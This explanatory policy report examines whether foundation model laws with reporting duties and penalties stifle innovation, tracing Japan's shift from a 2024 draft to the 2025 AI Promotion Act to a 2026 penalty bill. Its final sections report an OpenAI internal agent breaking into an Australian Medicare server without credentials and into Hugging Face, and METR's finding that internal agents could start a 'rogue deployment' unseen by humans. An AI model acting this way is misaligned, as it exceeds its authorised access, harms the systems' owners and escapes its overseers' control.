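# Can foundation model regulation with reporting duties and government penalties avoid stifling innovation?

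## What is a foundation model law with reporting duties and penalties?

A foundation model law with reporting duties and penalties requires companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to give a government or the public specified information about those models, and lets the state punish companies that do not comply. The information may cover how a developer tests a model, what risks the tests revealed, or what went wrong after release. The European Union, South Korea, China and two American states have laws with some of these features, and Japan is preparing one. Supporters want governments to learn of serious dangers in time to act. Critics fear that the paperwork and the threat of punishment will stifle innovation.

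A foundation model is an AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that people can then adapt to many tasks, such as drafting letters, writing computer code and answering a shop's customers. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, stress the large amounts of data and computing power needed to produce such a model and the variety of applications it can support. The EU's law calls it a general-purpose AI model. The most capable foundation models are known as frontier models, but the term has no agreed definition. Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, list rival definitions based on a model's ability relative to its competitors, its dangerous capabilities, or the computing power used to train it, and they note that some critics dismiss the term as hype. Each law therefore has to set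 its own definition, and a company may count as a frontier developer in one country but not in another.

Few companies are near that line. In March 2025 Bommasani and colleagues gave examples of frontier models from eight companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent in China. At the end of 2026 the strongest models available to the public come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them. The group is small because training is expensive. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected a single training run to cost billions and later tens of billions of dollars, more than any university or start-up could raise.

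### Why lawmakers single out the developer

Another business, called a downstream company, often stands between the developer and the user. For example, Benesse, a Japanese education company, offers its customers an AI helper for school research projects that runs on a system made by someone else. A downstream company can choose how to present the model and what to use it for, but it did not train the model and may know little about how it behaves in difficult conditions.

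That gap in knowledge is one reason to start with the developer. *中間とりまとめ* (2025), the interim report of a Japanese government study group (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会), observed that users often cannot find out how a developer dealt with risks during development. If the developer does not pass this information on, a downstream company may sell the system, or a customer may use it, without understanding what it can do.

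Existing law also covers users better than developers. Japan has already had criminal cases over a computer virus written with generative AI and a fraud committed with an AI-generated female persona, and ordinary criminal law applied to both. According to the news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案*, a Cabinet Office working group argued in November 2026 that criminal law and industry statutes deal with much of what users do, while no industry statute covers the companies that provide AI as a service. One member added that industry statutes apply close to the point of use, which leaves the development and testing of models without rules.

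An inspector cannot watch millions of users, but Belfield thought that oversight of frontier AI could concentrate on five to ten very large companies, for which compliance would cost a small fraction of what development does. Belfield acknowledges that this assumes the best models will keep needing enormous computing power. The study group had doubts about that, since highly capable models that did not depend on scale had already appeared. It also pointed out that a downstream company may train a model further, which changes the model's abilities and risks. The developer's report may therefore not accurately describe the model that reaches customers.

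### Four ways to regulate

Suppose a company plans to release a newly trained model next month, and its testers discover that the model can help an unskilled person break into some computer networks. What happens next depends on the kind of regulation the company works under.

Under voluntary commitments, testers write a memo about a problem they found, and managers decide whether to fix it, publish the finding, or do neither. Large American developers began making such commitments in July 2023, including promises to share information about managing risks and to invest in cybersecurity. A company that breaks its promise risks embarrassment and perhaps the loss of some customers. If a rival is about to release a better model, the managers can shorten the tests, and no official has the power to object.

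A reporting duty requires a company to share its findings about a model outside the company. Staff write up the finding in the form that the law prescribes, a lawyer checks it for trade secrets, and the company files it with an authority or posts it on its website. The release can still go ahead on the planned day, because the company needs nobody's permission. If a customer later uses the model to break into a hospital's network, the company must also file an incident report, which covers serious harm that a model has caused or come close to causing. Bommasani and colleagues favour incident reporting because, they argue, even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm. They add that existing agencies could often act on the reports without new powers over AI. The United States briefly had a federal reporting duty under a presidential order of October 2023, which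 required the developers of very large models to keep the government informed about their training. A new administration revoked the order in January 2025.

Under pre-release approval, a company no longer decides alone when to release a model. It gives outside evaluators access to the model, answers their questions and waits. Belfield describes how such a system might grow out of a reporting duty. Companies would at first only notify the government of a large training run. Later they would submit a risk assessment before starting one, much as the operator of a nuclear plant must make a written case that the plant is safe, and regulators might in time have to approve the run itself. The furthest step is what Belfield calls a release gate, where officials study independent test results and either authorise the model or send the developer back for more tests, safeguards or training. Belfield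 argued that this would burden few companies, and only once or twice a year, because frontier training runs were rare. That argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. The leading developers release new models many times a year, so a gate at release would stop them far more often than a gate at the start of training.

Liability after harm barely changes the company's Wednesday, because it doesn't have to file anything or wait for anyone. But its lawyers will ask how a judge would view the memo if the hospital sued, and that may be enough to get the flaw fixed. The study group listed the Japanese laws that already apply to various AI risks. For a self-driving car that malfunctions and injures someone, these include tort law and product liability law. The table listed a statute for every risk except the possibility that people lose control of an AI as capable as themselves, where the entry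 read "none". Liability works best when a victim can identify who caused the damage and the company can afford to pay for it, and neither is certain in a catastrophe.

Governments mix these methods. The EU's law requires developers of the riskiest foundation models to evaluate them and report incidents. China requires some public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch, which brings its system closer to pre-release approval. A reporting duty alone informs officials but leaves the decision with the company, so its value depends on what officials can do in response.

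### Hard law, soft law and two kinds of penalty

Hard law consists of binding rules backed by the state, while soft law consists of guidelines and voluntary commitments that a company may ignore without breaking the law. The EU AI Act is hard law because a developer that breaches it can face a fine. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, in which two ministries tell companies how to develop, provide and use AI responsibly, are soft law.

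According to the study group, penalties let public bodies compel a company that would otherwise refuse. But a rule that carries a penalty has to be precise, which takes time, and the finished rule is hard to update when the technology changes. Officials can revise guidelines quickly and with less harm to innovation, but guidelines rely on companies' goodwill. The group concluded that Japan should reserve legal regulation for matters where it could not expect companies to act voluntarily.

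A statute can also have little binding force, as with Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, found in *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* that the law's only direct obligation on businesses is to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures, and that it contains no penalties. Officials may still be able to name a company publicly, which FPF thinks could be a deterrent in Japan, where firms value their reputation.

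If a law has penalties, they may be direct or indirect. Suppose a developer skips a safety test that the law requires. Under a direct penalty, the state can fine the company for skipping the test. Under an indirect penalty, an official first asks for the results or orders the company to run the test, and the state can punish the company only if it refuses, lies or disobeys. Japan's working group chose indirect penalties in its outline of 18 November 2026, according to 日本時事新聞 (2026), *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象*. Indirect penalties let an honest company correct a mistake before it is punished, but a careless company also faces no penalty until an official makes a request or order.

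### What "stifling innovation" can mean

Separating innovation into four measurable outcomes is more useful than treating it as one quantity, as both opponents and defenders of these laws do.

1. Fewer new firms. The evidence would be the number of AI companies that people found, and how many of them find investors and survive. A report that costs a large company one lawyer's week may cost a start-up its only lawyer, and for this reason the study group wanted any general rules to be manageable for firms of every size.
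2. Slower or costlier releases. Here one would count the days between the end of a model's training and its release, the delay between its release in one country and in another, and the staff time that each report consumes.
3. Investment moving abroad. The signs would be a falling share of private AI investment, or laboratories and data centres that companies build in a neighbouring country instead.
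4. Slower adoption by users. Surveys can show what share of people and businesses use AI, and how that share changes after a law takes effect.

These outcomes can change independently, and they affect different people. Hardly any start-ups can afford to train a frontier model, so a law confined to frontier developers would hurt new firms mainly through the downstream companies that depend on those developers. 日本時事新聞 reported that Japan's working group had this in mind when it urged caution about placing the same duties on a company that only builds a service on a model whose safety the law already secures upstream.

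Adoption may even rise when rules tighten. In an international survey cited by the study group, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought current rules made AI safe to use, the lowest figure among the 17 countries surveyed, and 77% thought AI needed regulation. In a separate survey of 620 people who were undecided about generative AI or did not want to use it, 22% said a proper system for monitoring and auditing its use would change their minds, one of the most common answers. People do not always do what they tell pollsters they will, but these answers give some reason to think that distrust also slows adoption.

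Investment figures are harder to interpret. Japan ranked twelfth in the world for private AI investment in an index published in 2024, when it had no AI statute, so regulation of AI models cannot explain the low ranking. FPF points to other things that attract investors, including data, computing power, talent and the general ease of doing business. If investment fell after a new law, researchers would need to compare the fall with trends in similar countries before blaming the law.

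None of the four measures captures the damage done when a cautious manager drops a project before it starts. The study group worried that Japanese companies, which have a reputation for obeying the law carefully, might hold back from research and new services that the rules allowed.

### The comparable laws

Five laws serve as points of comparison, and they differ in how far they aim at foundation models.

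- The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its duties on the developers of foundation models began in August 2025, and the European Commission, which supervises those developers through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.
- California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing an earlier bill. The state's attorney general enforces it, and the Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports.
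- New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general will enforce it, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.
- South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026 under the Ministry of Science and ICT. It concentrates on "high-impact" uses, in health care for instance, but it may change soon: the journalist 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, one of which would let the state designate and manage high-risk models.
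- China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have been in force since August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which issued them with six other agencies, is the lead regulator.

Japan may soon have penalties too. On 27 November 2026, a government panel outlined a bill that would add them to the AI Promotion Act, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

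## What has Japan proposed, and why has it changed course twice?

Japan has reversed its position on AI penalties twice in less than three years. In February 2024 a small group working for the ruling party drafted a law that would have subjected developers of large foundation models to inspections, surcharges and criminal penalties. In May 2025 parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, a much softer law. In autumn 2026 the government began preparing an amendment that would add penalties. The 2026 plan covers fewer risks than the 2024 draft and leaves out several of the draft's duties.

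### The draft of February 2024

Five members of a working group under the Liberal Democratic Party's (LDP) AI project team made the first proposal. *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues, 2024), a set of slides on the legal governance of responsible AI, outlined a Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI. Four of the five were practising lawyers, and Ikegai was a professor at Hitotsubashi University. They wrote as volunteers, so the draft did not commit the party or the government.

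The authors observed that Europe, the United States and China were moving towards binding rules while Japan relied mainly on guidelines, and they described two ways this could go wrong. In one, a company from an emerging country launches a service in Japan built on its own frontier model. Its home country has not joined the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 countries agreed guidelines for AI developers in 2023. The Japanese government knows nothing about the model's specifications, training data or security, so it cannot estimate the risk.

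In the other scenario, a large American company voluntarily shares some information with Japan while all is well. When something goes wrong, it responds first to the American and European authorities, whose laws require it to answer. Japanese officials find out later and in less detail, and the damage may spread in the meantime.

Under the draft, the government would designate certain companies as "specified AI foundation model developers" according to the scale and purpose of their models. A designated company would have to set up internal systems for seven tasks:

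- testing models for safety in particularly high-risk areas, with both its own staff and outsiders;
- sharing information about risks with other companies and the government;
- investing in cybersecurity to protect unpublished model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training;
- having third parties find and report vulnerabilities;
- letting users know when generative AI is in use;
- publishing what its AI can and cannot do;
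- promoting research into the risks that AI poses to society.

These duties follow, almost line by line, the voluntary commitments that 15 companies had made in the United States. The proposal omits only the eighth commitment, to build frontier systems that help solve society's greatest problems, which a regulator could hardly have checked. Most of the companies likely to be designated had therefore already promised to do much of what the law would require. The law would add government checks on whether they kept those promises and penalties if they did not.

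The draft relied on co-regulation, in which the law states general duties and industry writes the detailed standards under government supervision. For instance, the statute would require outside safety testing, and a company or an industry association would publish a standard or code of conduct defining adequate testing. The draft cited two precedents: the technical standards that private bodies write for the EU AI Act, and a Japanese law on the transparency of digital platforms.

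Designated developers would report regularly on their compliance to the government or to a third party such as Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), the public body that evaluates models. Officials would review the reports, consult interested parties if they wished, and publish their assessment. In some cases, they would also ask for corrections. If a developer neglected its duties or an incident occurred, officials could demand further reports and inspect the developer's premises.

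The penalties would have been surcharges, which are payments an agency imposes, and criminal punishment. The slides are inconsistent about what would trigger them. One slide covers breaches of the reporting duty and of orders, while the summary slide covers breaches of duties and orders generally. Under the summary slide's wording, the state could have punished a company for skipping a safety test without first ordering it to run one.

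The draft also did not settle how to measure a model's scale, though it mentioned the number of parameters and the amount of training data as possible measures. It did not specify whether companies should notify the government before designation, or whether the law should reach only models in use in Japan. It left the size of the fines, the conduct that would deserve criminal punishment and the starting date for later discussion. Companies could tell from the draft what kind of law to expect, but they could not estimate what it would cost.

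### Industry's objections

BSA, a software industry trade association, sent the project team its comments on 11 April 2024 (BSA, 2024). Its members included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and IBM, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it did not represent every company that the government might have designated. BSA supported the draft's aims and the principle of co-regulation but opposed much of the detail.

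BSA wanted Japan to concentrate on high-risk uses of AI and urged caution about new duties for foundation models themselves. In health care, it argued, a system that decides whether an insurer will pay for treatment carries a higher risk than one that schedules appointments. That reasoning suits harms that depend on how someone uses a model, such as unfair refusals of credit or housing, but it works less well for a model that can help people attack computer networks, because the model brings that ability to every service built on it. BSA also warned against imposing obligations on spam filters and autocorrect, but the draft targeted designated foundation model developers and would hardly have affected such products.

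BSA's objections to reporting were more practical. It argued that broad requirements could overwhelm regulators with documents and force companies to disclose confidential information. It therefore proposed that officials explain why they needed each piece of information, keep it confidential, and let companies withhold anything that might contain trade secrets. Explaining each request would be a small burden on the government, but letting companies withhold possible trade secrets would be a much larger concession, because the details of how a frontier developer trains and tests its models are often both commercially valuable and necessary for judging whether the models are safe.

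BSA also asked the project team to remove the duties of outside testing and third-party vulnerability reporting, and recommended that companies instead use internal testers independent of the team that built the system. It pointed out that standards for auditing AI were immature, so two auditors might measure different things and get results that couldn't be compared. This concern was reasonable in 2024, but if a company's own employees did all the testing and the company could withhold whatever it considered secret, officials would learn little beyond what the company chose to tell them.

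The LDP was already cautious about binding rules. In *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), a white paper dated the same day as BSA's letter, the party's project team set out to make Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world. The team preferred to start with voluntary action, supported by soft law and only as much hard law as necessary.

### Why the government retreated

The government nevertheless considered regulating developers. In May 2024, *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (AI戦略チーム, 2024), a government team's paper on possible AI rules, devoted a separate part to the developers of high-impact, high-risk AI. The study group whose interim report discussed the merits of hard and soft law began work in July. It met seven times and heard from 15 researchers, businesses and other witnesses.

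The summary that AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 issued with that report in February 2025 gives the reasoning. AI could contribute greatly to Japan's development, but many people were anxious about it, and the country reportedly lagged behind others in developing and using it. To promote innovation while addressing risks, the group recommended funding and support for research, skills, data and computing power, and a combination of existing laws and guidelines to manage the risks. The government would investigate problems and give guidance, and businesses would cooperate.

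A general law with penalties did not fit this approach, because the group assumed that developers would usually answer the government's questions. The group left open the possibility of changing its position by calling for continued study of the rules that future risks might require.

Events abroad also weakened the case for binding rules. One argument in the 2024 draft was that Japan was falling out of step with the United States as well as Europe. Japan's Cabinet Office could still cite the American reporting order when it published a draft of the interim report in December 2024, but President Donald Trump revoked the order the next month, during the public comment period. At home, the LDP and its coalition partner had lost their lower house majority in October 2024, so a bill now needed votes from other parties. A law to promote AI was presumably easier to pass than one with criminal penalties,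 though the interim report's summary does not mention this.

AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 reported that the consultation drew 4,557 comments, 4,217 from individuals and 340 from 38 companies and other organisations. The organisations included newspaper publishers, record companies and an association for animated film, whose main worry about AI is often copyright. The totals do not show how many respondents wanted penalties for developers.

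New personnel cannot explain the retreat, because three people who wrote the stricter 2024 draft were present when the government settled on the softer law. AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), the minutes of the meeting on 4 February 2025, lists Okada, who sat on the strategy council, and Tonomura and Ikegai, who sat on the study group, among those attending.

### What the AI Promotion Act allows

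Parliament passed the Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The official outline on the government's Japanese Law Translation website first justifies the law by stating that Japan is "lagging behind in AI development and use". The Act created an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every cabinet minister attends, and required the government to adopt a basic plan for AI. In a later summary, the Cabinet Office said the goal was to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

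Article 16 contains the government's main tools for dealing with risk. As 日本時事新聞 explained, it lets the state gather information on trends in AI and analyse cases where improper development or use has infringed people's rights. Officials can then respond with guidance, advice, information and "other necessary measures". Neither Article 16 nor the duty to cooperate in Article 7 carries a penalty.

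In the earlier example, a developer's testers discover that a model can help an unskilled person break into computer networks. Officials who hear about it can ask what the company found and advise it to fix the problem, but they cannot force it to answer. It is also unclear how far Article 16 helps them before anyone is harmed, because its provision on analysing individual cases refers to infringements that have already happened.

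Japan's draft AI budget for fiscal 2026 was 502.7 billion yen, of which 455.9 billion was for strengthening the country's ability to develop AI, according to White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law*. The guidelines under the Act remained voluntary. In April 2026, Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* noted that they extended to overseas companies that provide or use AI services in Japan, but that they neither defined "appropriateness" nor set mandatory standards. Companies could therefore be unsure whether they had done enough to follow them.

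### What brought penalties back

The first push to revise the Act was about deepfakes and anime. In April 2026 the LDP's panel on AI and Web3 prepared recommendations urging the government to consider penalties for businesses that ignored requests for reports or information. According to Asia Today's *Japan ruling party seeks AI penalties over deepfakes, piracy* (2026), the panel cited overseas services that had produced images and videos resembling Japanese characters without permission. It wanted the operators to explain their safeguards, how they handled training data and what they had done to correct the problem. A few weeks later, in *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), the party called for moving from debating how strict regulation should be to designing trust.

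By autumn the government had shifted its attention to national security and public safety. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, the Jiji Press report on the bill, links the revision to a rise in cyberattacks that exploit advances in AI. The Cabinet Office set up a working group because of growing concern that people might misuse highly capable models, or the models might behave unexpectedly and endanger lives. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told an international conference on AI security on 9 November that Japan would review the Act and related rules. The Act already provided for such a review if international trends or social and economic conditions changed.

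The working group first met on 28 October 2026. Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs its seven members, who include the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, the main business federation. Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai, who helped write the 2024 draft, are also members. They have therefore taken part in proposing penalties, retreating from them and returning to them. This suggests that changed circumstances mattered more than a change of advisers. The minutes do not name speakers, so it is unclear what each of the three argued.

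日本時事新聞 reported that one member at that first meeting said voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some cases but not others, and that it might be time to make some disclosure compulsory. Another asked whether the state could demand a report when it only feared an infringement. But members warned against treating every problem as one for AI law, and against rules so vague that companies could not tell whether the rules covered them.

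The working group's paper of 18 November gave a more concrete reason for change. Some businesses had not cooperated with government surveys carried out under Article 16. 日本時事新聞 noted that the paper named neither the businesses nor the surveys, so readers cannot judge how serious the refusals were or whether the companies had good reasons. Even so, the finding undermines the assumption behind the softer law. The study group had reserved hard law for cases where voluntary action would fail, and the government now had such cases.

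### A narrow place for hard law

The officials who support the working group presented a grid at its second meeting, on 11 November. The grid divides AI by performance and risks by type, and the officials called for new legal duties in only one of the four combinations.

| | Specific risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| **AI above a set level of performance** | New binding rules | Existing laws and guidelines |
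| **Other AI** | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

A week later, the group described the specific risks as the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials, and unexpected AI behaviour that seriously disrupts society. The new rules do not cover a powerful model that gives bad financial advice, or a modest model that someone uses for an ordinary hacking attempt. The grid also leaves out the copied anime characters that prompted the LDP's recommendations in April, so the penalties now under serious consideration are for a different set of problems.

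The working group tried to protect innovation mainly through this narrow scope. It wrote that regulating the development and use of AI as such would not be appropriate, and that Japan did not need to change its basic policy of promoting both. Services whose design limits their risk, such as those built for one specialised purpose, might be exempt. The group had not yet chosen the performance level at which the duties would begin, which will largely determine how many companies the law affects.

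The proposals also changed which companies they covered. The 2024 draft proposed designating the developers of foundation models, while the 2026 group addressed companies that provide AI as a service. The difference may not matter for OpenAI or Anthropic, because each develops its own models and sells access to them. But a company that publishes an open-weight model and offers no service in Japan fits the new description poorly. One member of the group raised the related problem of open-weight models whose developer nobody can identify.

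### Five items for the statute

On 11 November the officials proposed four items for the law: a duty to take safety measures, reports to the government, a power to make recommendations, and a power to issue orders backed by penalties. The outline of 18 November, which members considered by correspondence, rearranged them and added Japan AISI. It listed:

1. a duty to take measures that protect people from the risks of AI;
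2. a duty to report when serious harm occurs, together with a government power to demand reports;
3. government powers to recommend safety measures and to order them;
4. penalties for breaching the reporting duty or an order;
5. a larger role for Japan AISI.

A company would file an incident report after serious harm, without waiting for a request. The power to demand reports would help officials who suspected a danger but lacked the facts. The working group considered it indispensable that the government could collect information quickly both when serious harm had occurred and when it might occur. This addresses the doubt about Article 16 and feared infringements.

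The penalties would be indirect. Some members had asked the group to consider direct penalties and emergency orders where public safety was at risk, but the outline rejected direct penalties for acts and omissions in developing or using AI.

The outline left two details unclear. The first was whether a company could be penalized for ignoring a recommendation. The group wrote in one place that penalties would apply when a company ignored a recommendation or a request for a report, but its list of items mentioned breaches of the reporting duty and of orders. If companies could be penalized for ignoring recommendations, recommendations would work much like orders. Second, a company that stayed silent after a serious accident would breach its reporting duty even if no official had asked it anything, but the outline did not make clear whether the state could then punish it at once. If officials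 had to ask first, a company might gain from hiding an accident and hoping nobody found out.

The outline also tried to limit the burden of compliance. It included commitments to seek consistency with foreign rules for the sake of global companies, consider how to protect trade secrets, make the criteria clear and predictable, and avoid duplicating reports required by other laws. BSA had raised several of these points in 2024. The five items omit periodic compliance reports, compulsory outside testing and industry-written standards, which were all central to the 2024 draft.

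### What the companies asked for

Six companies gave evidence on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from the United States. The Cabinet Office asked how they viewed AI risks, what they were doing about them and what rules they thought necessary. The written submissions of Sakana AI and OpenAI are not public. 日本時事新聞 described three of the other submissions, which show that frontier developers disagree about regulation.

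Anthropic told the working group that voluntary efforts by AI developers were insufficient, and it supported clear, binding rules and government supervision only for developers of the most advanced models. It proposed compulsory reports on serious incidents and a risk report every six months. In return, it wanted several countries to accept the same model evaluation and report, and a company's existing report under the Hiroshima AI Process to count towards its legal duty.

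Google was more guarded. It considered a rigid approach unwise and asked Japan not to impose duties that companies must meet before offering an AI system. If the government required incident reports, Google wanted them to match existing cyber incident reports and to cover only cases such as those that had actually caused serious damage in Japan. It also argued that safety standards should apply to every business, regardless of its size, its nationality or whether it published its model's weights.

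SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer in the SoftBank group, was mainly concerned about fairness between domestic and foreign companies. It asked the government to demand only necessary information and to avoid excessive burdens over trade secrets. It warned that if the law failed to reach services that foreign companies ran from servers abroad, the burden would fall on the domestic companies that complied.

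The outline met several of these requests, at least in principle. SB Intuitions got a statement that foreign services should be covered if they had a certain level of use in Japan, though this doesn't settle whether Japan can enforce the law abroad. It also got a promise to consider trade secrets. Google got a commitment to avoid duplicate reporting, and the outline does not require approval before release. Google also wanted reports limited to actual damage, but this was only partly met. The compulsory incident report concerns harm that has occurred, but the government also wants to collect information when harm is possible. The outline's thresholds for performance and domestic use also conflict with Google's request for standards that apply to everyone.

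Anthropic's support for binding incident reports and government supervision closely matches the outline. Its proposals on six-monthly reports and the Hiroshima AI Process do not appear in the account of the outline, which commits Japan to consistency with other countries' rules but does not accept one report for all of them. This does not prove that the companies shaped the text, because officials had proposed the duties and the orders backed by penalties before the group discussed the companies' views, and the group could see for itself that foreign providers and trade secrets would cause difficulty.

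### The bill outline of 27 November

The government's AI strategy panel presented an outline of the bill on 27 November. The government wants to finish the bill soon and submit it to the Diet, Japan's parliament. Jiji Press emphasised the duty of advanced AI services to guard against cyberattacks, and said the panel apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

The duties would fall on companies that have a certain number of users in Japan and provide high-performance AI capable of causing serious incidents, according to *日本拟修改人工智能法* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese account of a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo. These companies would have to make their models refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and prevent the models from accidentally breaking into another company's servers. Users of AI would not face the penalties. The precise criteria will come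 later.

If officials concluded that a company's model gave too much help to would-be attackers, they would first recommend that the company improve its safeguards. If the company ignored the recommendation, they would issue an order, and it would face a penalty only if it disobeyed the order. This sequence resolves most of the uncertainty about recommendations in the 18 November paper. It gives a cooperative company two chances to fix a problem without punishment, but it could be slow if the model is already helping someone attack a hospital. The reports of the bill outline do not describe a faster process for emergencies.

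The size of the penalties is unconfirmed until the government publishes the bill. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, an article on a Pakistani technology site, reports penalties of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders and up to a year in prison for individuals. The Jiji report and the Chinese account of Kyodo's report give no figures, and the working group had left the type and amount of penalties open nine days earlier. Faisal's figures may come from the outline itself or from Japanese reporting on it.

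Faisal also reports details that the other two accounts omit. Officials could inspect a company's premises if its safeguards were inadequate, and could publicly name companies that defied recommendations or orders. Companies would face penalties for false reports. Japan AISI would run technical assessments to help the government judge a model's performance and safeguards. The government would designate providers based on their number of users and their products' performance. Faisal expects the bill to reach the ordinary Diet session that opens in January 2027. If these details are correct, the bill brings back designation and inspection, two tools from the 2024 draft that the outline of 18 November did not list.

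The table compares the three approaches. Its last column combines the working group's 18 November paper with reports of the bill outline, and marks the points for which Faisal is the only source.

| | Draft of February 2024 | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Plans of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Discussion draft by five members of an LDP working group | In force | Outline of a bill to amend the Act |
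| **Main target** | Designated developers of foundation models | Businesses that use AI, in general terms | Providers of high-performance AI services with a certain level of use in Japan |
| **Risks** | Broad, including risks to society and individual rights | Broad | Cyberattacks, terrorism with weapons such as biological agents, and dangerous unexpected behaviour |
| **Safety duties** | Seven, based on US voluntary commitments | None beyond cooperation with government policy | Measures against the specified risks |
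| **Detailed standards** | Written by companies or industry associations | Voluntary government guidelines | Undecided |
| **Reports** | Periodic compliance reports, and others on demand | Voluntary answers to government surveys | Reports of serious harm, and others on demand |
| **Government powers** | Review, requests for correction, inspection | Investigation, guidance, advice | Recommendations and orders; inspection and public naming, according to Faisal |
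| **Penalties** | Surcharges and criminal penalties, amounts undecided | None | Indirect penalties; up to 100 million yen and one year in prison, according to Faisal |
| **Foreign companies** | Geographical scope undecided | Covered by voluntary guidelines | Covered if use in Japan reaches a certain level |

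## Why make reports compulsory instead of relying on voluntary disclosure?

Japan's AI Promotion Act relied on companies to answer officials' questions voluntarily, and some ignored government surveys. This gives Japan a reason to consider compulsion, but it doesn't show whether a government would learn more from compulsory reports than from voluntary ones. Some developers already publish long reports on their models' risks, often voluntarily. A legal duty is worth imposing only if it makes companies disclose information they would otherwise withhold, or disclose it sooner.

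### What developers know and governments do not

Officials can test a model once it is on sale, but they cannot see the models a developer keeps for its own use, the logs of what those models do, or the safety tests the developer did not publish. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. They reported that outsiders lack information about data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release, and the effects of models after release.

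A pilot study in early 2026 identified a risk that nobody could have found by testing public products. METR, a non-profit organisation in California that tests frontier models, examined developers' internal AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how staff used them. METR published the study as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents would run on their own without human knowledge.

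A government that relies on voluntary disclosure learns least about the companies that don't volunteer. Four companies let METR in voluntarily, and a government might get the same information from them by asking, but they were only half of the eight companies that Bommasani and colleagues had named as makers of frontier models.

Developers may not know the dangers either, and this objection is harder to answer. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet accepted in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* that developers see more of their models than anyone else, but added that even they do not yet know the full extent of the risks. A duty to report does not make a company look for problems. It may even discourage looking, because a company that monitors its models less will have less to report. A reporting duty therefore works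 better alongside a duty to test and monitor.

### The Medicare breach

The PM&C officials were reviewing a case in which a government learned late of a breach. In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and failed. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information.

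The agent ran on an unreleased model that lacked the safeguards on OpenAI's public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). OpenAI noticed the breach only when it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs, after learning that its agents had also hacked the American technology company Hugging Face. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the website, on 10 September, using an address meant for public tip-offs.

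The delay had three parts, and a reporting duty would have affected them differently.

| Period in 2026 | Length | What happened | Likely effect of a duty to report within three days of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI had not yet documented the breach | None, because the company had nothing to report |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI investigated but did not tell Australia | A cut to about three days |
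| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The news travelled from Services Australia to the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials | Little, unless the law named an office to receive reports |

A deadline would therefore have cut nearly four weeks from Australia's thirteen-week delay. Most of the rest came from weak monitoring at OpenAI, and some from the government. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. PM&C criticised the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure, but also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, not novel incidents of this kind.

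Those four weeks mattered even though the immediate damage was small. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the vulnerability existed, so the hole the agent had used was still there almost three months later, and a criminal could have found it too. A report can help prevent the next accident, because the victim can repair the weakness and other people know what to look for, although critics of reporting duties are right that it doesn't prevent the accident it describes. For example, the discovery of the Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to the Medicare breach.

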